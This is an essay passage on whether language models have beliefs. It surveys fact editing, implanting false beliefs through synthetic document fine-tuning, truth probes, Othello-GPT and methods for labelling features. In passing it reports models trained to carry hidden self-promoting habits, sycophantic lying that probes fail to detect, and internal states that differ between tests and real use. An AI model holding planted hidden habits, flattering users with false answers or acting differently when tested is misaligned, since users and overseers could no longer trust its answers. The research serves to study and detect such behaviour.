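In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a GPT model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They looked for the layers that mattered most when the model recalled a fact about a subject, and altered one of them. The change carried over to some new sentences about the tower, but it worked in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the landmarks of Rome may take a second edit. Later testers also found that some rewordings made the model say Paris again. A person who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome also believes that Rome has the Eiffel Tower, so the edit seems to have changed what follows the words "Eiffel Tower" more than it changed a belief.

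Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEdit, which accepts instructions such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. To implant whole stories, they split each story into single-sentence claims. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a story but failed to produce a coherent belief, and giving it more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help.

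The researchers had trouble making the claims short enough for the method but complete enough to understand. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is short, but readers can't tell which amendment it refers to. AlphaEdit identifies the subject of a sentence by the activations at the subject's last token, which also contain information about everything earlier in the sentence. The method therefore has no representation of the subject alone to attach the new fact to. This is roughly what Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have expected, although a method designed for short associations may just be unsuited to stories.

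Further training implants facts more successfully, but it can disturb unrelated beliefs. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all take some claim for granted, and train the model on them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) used this method to give the model Qwen3-14B hidden habits, such as promoting itself, with documents that mentioned invented companies and people. When the researchers then asked the model whether various things were real or fictional, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real had risen from 1% to 55%, and to the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, from 3% to 53%.

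Much of the damage came from how the researchers applied the training, so the result is weaker evidence against separable beliefs than it first appears. They had trained a finished assistant. They then tried training the raw model the assistant was made from, recording the change in its weights, and adding that change to the assistant's weights. This implanted the new beliefs just as well, but the figure for Harry Potter rose only to 25% and the figure for the Tyrell Corporation only to 18%. In a separate test with five false facts, this procedure implanted the facts a little less strongly than ordinary training (82 against 93 on a scale of 100) but avoided 73% of the drift in the model's statements about made-up things.

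A loss of general knowledge can also have little to do with the new belief. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones. On 14,042 exam questions, the first copy scored 4.39 percentage points below the original model but only 0.31 points below the second, a difference small enough to be chance. This suggests that most of the loss came from further training itself rather than from the false belief.

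Beliefs in these models are therefore separable, but how separable depends on the method. Nobody has changed only one belief and those closely related to it. But Henry's case doesn't require that much precision, since nobody tests whether he forgot anything else during his nap.

### Whether models reason from implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues also ran the most thorough test of whether an implanted fact connects with other beliefs. They chose 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, to contradictions of basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. They implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using AlphaEdit, a persuasive instruction in the prompt, or fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

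To see how widely the false claim about cakes affected the model's answers, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Someone who thinks that cakes bake at 450°F should expect hotter kitchens and ovens that wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Both prompting and fine-tuning led models to use most of the implanted facts in such tasks. A model that had learned the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

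The researchers challenged the models by telling them that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while fine-tuned models usually defended it unless it was blatantly false. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as one. It is hard to say whether that model believed the law, much as it was hard to say what Mrs T believed.

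Two further results support the idea that a belief depends on related beliefs. A claim's prior plausibility to the model predicted fairly well how deeply the model would come to believe it, so new beliefs were deeper when they fitted the old ones. Models fine-tuned on paraphrases of a single text did about as well on direct questions about the fact as models fine-tuned on varied documents, but they used the fact much less in distant tasks. The models trained on paraphrases resembled Paul in Stich's story, who has a sentence from a future science in his head but none of the theory that goes with it.

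The varied documents may have worked partly because they taught the neighbouring beliefs directly. Each set described a world in which the fact was true, including some of its consequences. If a document mentions that bakery kitchens are hot, a model that later says so may be recalling the document rather than inferring it. The estimates several steps removed from the fact are better evidence of inference, because the documents are less likely to have covered them.

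Tian and Rizoiu found much weaker connections after training models on 1,000 short statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In all eight models, the false capital was then a more likely sentence completion than the true one at least 95.8% of the time on average. They also had the models use their knowledge in a game that the training had not mentioned. A board shows eight cities, which the model cannot see. The model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule converts its answers into a choice of city.

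| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game picks the false capital, after true / false training | Game picks the true capital, after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

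Someone who believed that Berlin was the capital of France would say yes to any group of four that included Berlin. Most of these models still answered as if the capital were Paris. The rule hides small effects, because the true and false capitals differ on only four of the seven questions, and the false one normally has to match three of those four answers to be selected. But even on individual questions that distinguished the two, the smallest model's answers matched the false capital only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% for models trained on true statements.

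Mrs T did better, since she still used her isolated belief about McKinley to choose the red button. The models in the game kept their other beliefs about France and mostly acted on those. They had acquired something closer to a habit of finishing a sentence in a certain way. These results may differ from Slocum and colleagues' because the training texts were repetitive in one study and varied in the other, although the two studies also used different models and tests.

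A model can also repeat one part of a false story without another. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, often without the false number, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. When they trained it on posts that gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests, it still repeated the story about arrests. A log that records "police arrested 183 arsonists" as a single belief would not show this, because the model can drop the number and keep the claim about arrests.

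Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make beliefs as separable as possible. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about false facts, stating each document's fact before it in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new facts in that part and counted an answer as a success if it relied on the new fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. Part of the rise came from the model no longer mentioning the prompt. The original model often went along with a fact but almost always said where it had found it.

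To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers used the technique that had produced Anthropic's "spider" direction. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the original model's activations when it processed a false fact from the prompt, but they hardly appeared in the trained model's. The trained model was still more likely than a fine-tuned one to back down when a user challenged it, and the researchers designed it to return to normal when the prompt contains no fact. A state that lasts for only one conversation is more like a barrister's acceptance of her client's innocence than like belief.

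Training a model on behaviour can also produce the belief behind it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained on the immediate reactions that a person with a certain core belief would have. The models also changed in many other ways, and in two of the three areas studied, the new belief predicted behaviour outside the questionnaire that measured it. The changes appeared where a theory of human cognition had predicted. This is a point in favour of laws stated in terms of content, since the theory was written for people and doesn't mention a network's weights. But a model trained on human writing may have picked up human patterns of belief from it, so the result is weak evidence about minds with a different origin.

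### What truth probes detect

Researchers can also look inside a model for a sign of which sentences it takes to be true, instead of implanting beliefs. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to separate true sentences from false ones using the model's activations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that such probes, when trained on sentences like "Paris is in France", failed on negated sentences like "Paris is not in Australia", though anyone who understands "not" can judge both.

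In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation. Activations, they argued, contain a general direction for truth and another direction along which true sentences lie one way if they are affirmative and the opposite way if they are negated. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences has no way to tell the directions apart, so it mixes them:

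score = t(g + pq),

where g is the strength of the general signal and q the strength of the other. If g is 1 and q is 2, "Paris is in France" scores 3, but "Paris is not in Australia", which is equally true, scores −1.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the balance between these signals depends on the layer. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences sorted negated ones almost perfectly backwards. In the middle layers, where the general signal was stronger, it sorted them correctly. Someone who examined only one layer could therefore reach either conclusion. The probes did worse when the model had to work something out, as with "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The paper concludes that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled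 facts.

The best-known positive evidence is Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2023 report that probes trained on one subject worked on quite different ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone could explain this. A classifier that sees only words, trained on sentences about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, has an accuracy of 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, no better than chance. Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 0.97 in models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. However, when the probes were trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", their accuracy was 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger one. The training sentences need enough variety to rule out the wrong patterns, and researchers can't always tell in advance which wrong patterns a probe could learn.

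### "True" and "widely believed"

Even a probe that never makes a mistake may not detect truth. Suppose a researcher trains it on a thousand sentences about where cities are. Most people with an atlas would accept all the true sentences and reject all the false ones, so a probe for "widely believed" would also get a perfect score. To tell the two properties apart, the researcher needs sentences on which they differ, such as common misconceptions and truths that few people know.

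We can also expect language models to represent what people believe, because they learn by predicting what people write, and people write what they believe, whether or not it is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that truth probes are likely to capture an overlap between truths about the world and widely accepted beliefs. Friedman and Duede add other things the probes might capture, such as what is reasonable or what experts believe. The difference matters for ascribing beliefs because a mind can represent that most people believe something without believing it itself.

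Slocum and colleagues provide a partial test by applying probes trained on general knowledge to models in which false claims had been implanted by fine-tuning. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probes mostly classed the implanted claim as true and the claim it had replaced as false. The probes were therefore not detecting truth, or what people believe, since few people think, for example, that cakes bake at 450°F. They could still have been detecting what the training texts presented as common knowledge. One conversation generated for training says that professional bakers universally recognize 450°F as the right temperature.

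The same probes also classed a claim as true when a model had only read it in a prompt, although models often dropped such claims under pressure. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge, caught most of the implanted facts in a smaller model. It missed all the claims about events too recent for the model to have known about, and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. It seemed to be partly detecting how normal a text was, since the synthetic documents used more words for surprise, and that difference would not mean the model disbelieved the claim.

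Stich could point out that people label the training sentences, and that they label as true what they themselves believe. The probe then finds where the model's representations match the researchers' opinions. This isn't a problem for facts like the location of Paris, but it makes the probe little help with claims on which a model might be more accurate than the people who study it.

### Four conditions for belief

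In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief. As Friedman and Duede summarise them:

- *Accuracy*: it is true in cases where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it fits logically and semantically with the system's other representations.
- *Uniformity*: it takes the same form across different subjects.
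- *Use*: it typically helps to guide what the system does.

Large models come close to meeting the accuracy condition for simple facts, because probes at suitable layers correctly classify both affirmative and negated sentences as true or false. The evidence is weaker for sentences that require counting or several steps of arithmetic. It is also only as good as the labels, so it cannot show whether the probes detect "accurate" or "accurate or widely accepted".

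Coherence varies from fact to fact. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. To predict which answers would stay correct, they asked about related facts and multiplied the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly but answers two related questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the fact's score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In a larger set of tests, accuracy for Qwen2.5-32B fell by 16.0% on the highest-scoring facts and by 25.7% on the lowest-scoring. The other three models showed the same pattern. Beliefs are thus somewhat more stable when the model also answers related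 questions correctly, as holists would predict, but the gap is modest and many answers about low-scoring facts stayed correct too.

The evidence conflicts on whether language models represent truth the same way across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks usually point in nearly unrelated directions and often fail to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also argue that the usual measure of the angle between two probes is misleading because it counts thousands of dimensions along which activations hardly vary. An adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the usual one.

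Their probes failed, however, on what they call sycophantic lying. They asked the model a science question, then asked again after the user had claimed expertise and stated a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55 at detecting such lies, where 0.5 is chance. The model may represent this kind of falsehood differently, and a probe trained on all the kinds together worked well. Or some of the switches may not have been lies, since a person who hears that a mathematician disagrees may sincerely change her mind. Counting every switch as a lie assumes that the model's belief stayed the same, which is part of what the probe was supposed to test.

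If a model represents truth in several different ways, it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition as stated. On Egan's account this would not matter much, because everyday psychology requires only that the system can treat claims on different subjects as true, not that it always uses the same mechanism to do so. Uniformity seems more important for building a single lie detector than for deciding whether a model has beliefs.

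Use is the condition with the weakest support. Marks and Tegmark could make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse, by changing its activations. But when Ying and colleagues shifted activations along the most general truth direction, the model did slightly worse at preferring correct answers. Directions specific to one subject worked better. The general direction may therefore carry information that the model doesn't use. Tian and Rizoiu's game provides similar evidence from behavior, since a strong preference for one answer often had little influence on a decision that should have depended on it.

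Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, separate two questions that these four conditions combine: whether models represent the world, and whether they are disposed to act as beliefs and desires require. They answer yes to the first, drawing on several philosophical theories of representation. Different theories require that internal states carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, or arise through selection. They argue that language models meet all of these requirements, with training as the form of selection. They also reject the common objection that a system trained only to predict words cannot represent anything but words.

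Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question about action open. A belief explains an act only together with a desire, so it matters whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of a goal. They find suggestive evidence in how models play games, but do not think it is decisive.

This division of the question seems right. Representing that cakes bake at 450°F requires less than believing it, and the representation could influence one answer without influencing the next. The experiments with implanted facts also mostly test a model on one request at a time. They can show that a model uses a fact when asked for an oven program, but they rarely let it pursue an aim of its own over a longer period. Without that, it is difficult to tell a settled belief from a premise the model adopts for the task.

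## Do researchers' concepts fit what models represent?

The experiments on implanted facts and truth probes started from categories that people had chosen, such as "true" and "false". A model might use different categories. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a complete list of what the model ought to represent. Such a list exists for a board game, and the standard test case is Othello-GPT, the small network that Grzankowski considered a possible spark of real intelligence.

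### Black and white, mine and yours

Two players, one using black discs and the other white, play Othello on a board of 64 squares. Each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over to show the player's colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares with no mention of colours or rules. The trained network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games does not fully explain this result. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

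They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only multiply the activations by weights and add, never had an error rate below 20%, little better than the roughly 27% they achieved on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, reduced the error rate to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that no linear probe can read.

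Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and changed the labels. They classed each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. These are the lowest error rates they report for any layer:

| Type of probe | Categories | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
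| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose the network stores m and t perfectly, and a linear probe for "black" computes

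score = am + bt + c,

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases of a black disc give a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these shows that c must be positive. The two cases of a white disc give a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, so c must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both. A non-linear probe succeeds because it can combine m and t by itself, which means that some of the work of finding the colours happens in the probe.

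A later paper, *How High Is 0.6?*, supports this reading by comparing linear probes on the network's activations with a classifier that uses where each player has placed discs but ignores flips. The classifier identifies disc colours with 76.8% accuracy, slightly better than the probe's 74.5%. For "mine" and "theirs", the probe reaches 98.6% and the classifier only 80.8%. The network also seems to store this information in linear form only once. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that when researchers deleted the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three options.

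Both teams also tested whether the network uses the information the probes detect. Li and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished games and adjusted the activations until their probe's output changed to a different state for one chosen square. They compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted each missing or extra move as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. It was lower still, 0.06, for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

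These interventions support both sets of labels equally. On any given turn, changing a black disc to white also changes it from mine to yours, or from yours to mine, so both teams were altering the same thing. The labels "mine" and "yours" do give simpler laws. One "mine" direction has the same effect on every turn, whereas a law about "black" needs one direction for Black's turns and the opposite direction for White's. Nanda and colleagues also found components of the network that draw only on the current player's earlier moves, and others that draw only on the opponent's. That pattern makes more sense if the network sorts discs into mine and yours.

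### What the correction shows

Stich could call the first set of labels a small case of parochialism. People who watch a game of Othello see black and white discs, and researchers looked for those colors in the model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that most people would picture the board this way, although the rules about legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own. Nanda and colleagues also warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

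But the new labels still ascribed content, in words as ordinary as the old ones, and the researchers didn't have to resort to labels like "pattern P" and "pattern Q". The evidence for the new labels was that simpler probes and simpler interventions worked, which did not depend on how much the network resembles the people who study it. Stich's argument depends on everyday content being relative to the ascriber in a way that can't be fixed. Here the researchers did fix it, at least for a system whose whole world they already understood.

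Linear probes suit Othello-GPT because the network's own units also work on weighted sums, so they can directly use whatever a linear probe can read. Without such a reason, preferring linear probes could be another human convenience, because whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the concept a researcher chooses. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call it a non-linear representation of distance, while another could call it a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation.

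The word "mine" should not be taken too literally, since the network plays for both sides in turn. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls the same categories "current" and "opponent", and the results don't depend on the choice of words. The paper also points out that using a separate probe for each square ignores the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts, so the corrected description may still leave out some of the structure.

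It also fits some parts of the game better than others. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the right moves from an earlier layer than the whole board. As the board fills up, more of the remaining empty squares become legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut. Changing the board representation still changed the network's moves in these positions, which suggests that the network also uses the board.

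Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that did not rely on probes. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, though producing two legal moves in a row was harder. The researchers then gave pairs of models the same games and looked for a linear transformation to map one model's activations onto the other's. The mapped activations had a cosine similarity of 69% to 97% with the other model's, where 100% means that they point in the same direction. (The figure in the abstract is up to 99%.) Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence that language models learn the board than the earlier studies provided.

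It looks weaker in two ways. First, the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves 27 to 38% of the time on random games, so it is unlikely that the models all shared an accurate picture of the board. Second, a high similarity shows that two models have something in common, but not what it is. Both might be recording which squares players had already used. Finding out requires proposing labels and testing them, as the earlier teams did.

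### How features get their names

Researchers studying a language model have no equivalent of a game board to check their labels against. A sparse autoencoder can supply millions of directions, but its training does not depend on whether anyone can understand them, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A person or another language model has to label the directions afterwards.

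In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a description of each neuron in GPT-2. To score a description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of some text, then compared the predictions with the real activations. Of more than 300,000 neurons, a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher, where 1 is perfect.

A label can score perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a unit is active on 10 passages out of 100, and those 10 are all in French. The label "French text" predicts its activity perfectly. So does "text with many accented letters", if none of the other 90 passages contains any. A passage in Portuguese would tell the two labels apart, but only if someone thinks to include one. The OpenAI team acknowledged the general problem that their test cannot distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely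 correlates with it.

In a separate test later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues looked for text that fitted the GPT-4 description of a neuron but did not activate it, and for text that activated the neuron but did not fit the description. They found high error rates even among the descriptions with the best scores. When they intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

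Researchers have since made the tests stricter. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a description as a hypothesis to be tested on near misses as well as clear examples. One test it lists checks whether the same description also fits unrelated features, which would make it too vague to identify any of them. The paper also separates claims that a single label tends to combine. For example, a feature might be active on favourable film reviews, and amplifying it might make the reviews a model writes more favourable, but the model might still not use that feature to judge whether a review is favourable.

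A feature can be flawed even when its label is accurate. *DECODE* (2026) describes "feature absorption", in which a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, because another feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "short" if the autoencoder has a separate feature for that word. An accurate label would then be "words that begin with S, except 'short'". A strange label is therefore poor evidence that the model has a strange concept, since the oddity may come from the autoencoder. A familiar label can also mislead, because a language model used to write labels has learned its concepts from human writing and will tend to find a familiar phrase for almost any set of passages.

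### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer methods describe activations directly in English. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, called activation oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The oracles could recover facts that researchers had trained into a model, even when the text the model was processing didn't mention those facts.

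A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, describes a model's activations in words without needing a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector where a word would normally go and writes a short description. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the pair when its vector is close to the original. For several Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations at one layer.

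Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures the wrong thing, because a description can contain enough information to identify a state and still be false of it. In a well-known example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, a guest at a party asks who the man drinking a martini is, and the listener knows which man she means even though his glass contains water. Similarly, the reconstructor can recover the right vector from a wrong phrase as well as from a correct one, as long as the wrong phrase is used consistently.

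Nothing in this reward requires readable English, so the developers first trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude had written of the preceding text, and penalised it for drifting from that style. This keeps the descriptions fluent but doesn't ensure that they are true. The developers relied on further tests for their main findings. In one, the verbalizer's description at the end of a line of verse indicated that Claude planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time.

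That is good evidence that the description was at least partly right, but such tests less easily show that a model has a belief. In another experiment, the researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded, and the model's choices changed accordingly. They took this to reveal what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the altered state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since either would respond to the edit in the same way. They make a similar point about descriptions of a model as thinking it is being tested. Something inside the model does differ between tests and real use, but it could be responding to how artificial the prompt looks.

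These methods also tend to lose anything that English expresses badly, because all the information has to pass through an English description. This matters for the dispute about content because the score doesn't show whether the unrecovered 20 to 40% of the variance is noise or unimportant detail, or whether it includes contents that the verbalizer can't put into words.

The method behind Anthropic's "spider" direction is limited to an even narrower set of concepts, because it finds one direction for each token. But it gives some indication of how much of a model's processing is closely tied to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the activations that researchers can build by adding together a few of these directions the "J-space". Most of the model's features lie outside it. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still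 parse its input and write fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The method produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

The size of the J-space is mainly evidence about what a model is ready to say, so it doesn't show that most of what the model represents is beyond human description. Models also keep track of things like a word's part of speech or the length of a line of text. A model can represent a word as a noun without being about to say "noun", and researchers can still describe that state in plain English.

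### Contents that people have no words for

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that AI systems may have alien content, meaning content that people do not, or cannot, express in their present languages. Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* examines their argument. Suppose an AI system identifies the crucial factor behind some outcome. The factor might be an undetected disease, in which case people lack only a name for it. But it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would hardly know what sort of thing to look for. Cappelen and Dever also suggest that a system's outputs might not be true or false at all, but express something like constraints on probabilities. They argue that this is possible even if the outputs look like English sentences, because the form of a sentence does not guarantee what kind of meaning it has.

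Eklund thinks it matters whether a language only has unfamiliar predicates or has a different structure from ours. Nelson Goodman's "grue" is an example of an unfamiliar predicate. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. There could easily be languages with predicates so odd that people would struggle to learn them, but Eklund does not call such languages alien, because their sentences work the same way ours do. He calls a language alien only if its structure differs from ours. Its sentences might be built from parts that are neither names nor predicates, or they might describe the world without having truth conditions.

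Othello-GPT offers a mild example of an unfamiliar predicate. Someone who had only the words "black" and "white" would have to define the network's category as "black on Black's turns and white on White's turns", which sounds as contrived as "grue". Likewise, someone who had only "mine" and "yours" would have to define "black" as "mine on Black's turns and yours on White's turns". Goodman made the same point about "green" and "blue", which would seem contrived to people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite. Which predicates seem natural depends partly on the words one already has. Researchers could describe Othello-GPT's category quickly because English already had the words they needed.

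Differences of structure are harder to establish. The philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that nothing rules out sentences made up entirely of expressions of one type. "Socrates Plato" seems to be such a sentence, and it looks strange. But if speakers put two names side by side to say that the people named are identical, it is only an unusual way of writing "Socrates is Plato". Agustín Rayo has described a language in which strings of symbols, all of one kind, correspond to sets of possible worlds, as coordinates correspond to points on a map. Eklund asks what would make these strings representations at all, since anyone can pair strings with sets of worlds on paper. He also asks whether they would be alien or only look alien. The answer may depend on the speakers. If they translate the language into ordinary names and predicates when they think, it is only superficially alien. Eklund is not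 sure this is right. He believes alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't.

Eklund gives one reason to take the possibility seriously in AI. On Noam Chomsky's view, people learn language with the help of inborn structures specific to it, whereas neural networks use general learning methods. If so, a language model's sentences might have a different structure from the same sentences written by a person. Eklund calls this a speculation with all sorts of problems, and he accepts that a general learner could acquire the ordinary structure. The experiments on grammatical number fit this last point, since models represent whether a subject is plural and use this to choose a verb. But the experiments concern grammar and do not show what the sentences mean to the model, if they mean anything.

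In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason that has more to do with training. They hold, much as Dretske did, that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training preserved it for that reason. A language model's training preserves whatever states help it predict text and, later, give answers that people rate as accurate. The most useful things to track might be ones that people have had no reason to name, even though people wrote the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this only as a possibility and do not identify a state that represents such a thing.

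If their theory of content is right, a state could have a definite content that no researcher can express, which is what Stich's critics wanted to say about Mrs T. But the theory would not help anyone find out what that content is, and laws that nobody can state in terms of content are of little use to a science. In practice, researchers would have to describe such a state by its causes and effects, as Stich recommended.

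If an AI system's concepts did not match those of researchers, it would also be unclear what counts as an honest answer from it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the system's own model of the world. A weather program asked whether the sun was shining should say yes if its model makes sunshine more likely than not. This definition applies only if the program's model includes sunshine. Friedl and colleagues therefore assume that the system and its developers use the same set of variables, and they leave open what honesty would require without that assumption.

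### Adding words to the human vocabulary

If English has no word for something a model represents, people could make one up. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued for this in their 2025 paper "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary". They want new words for human concepts that people need to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to convey something definite.

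One method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary. Researchers freeze the existing weights and train only the new word's vector, using examples of the responses the word should produce. In one demonstration, a new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and in another, a new word made its answers more varied. Both demonstrations taught the model a word for something people already understand, so they don't show that people can learn a new concept from a model.

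A follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues later in 2025 came closer to that. They asked models to explain in English what the new words meant, and tested each explanation by putting it in a prompt in place of the word. Some explanations produced the intended behaviour even though they contained words that seemed unrelated to it to a human reader. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". They are a practical example of Šekrst and Geld's worry, since an English phrase can have the right effect on a model without telling a person what the model represents. They also suggest that an English word can play a different role for a model than for people.

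The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up concepts from people. In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from the weaker ones it had considered. To find new concepts, they kept directions that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players. They then trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and dropped the concepts that did not help it choose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

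In the final stage, four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, although some improved much more than others. With so few players, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play or the puzzle format.

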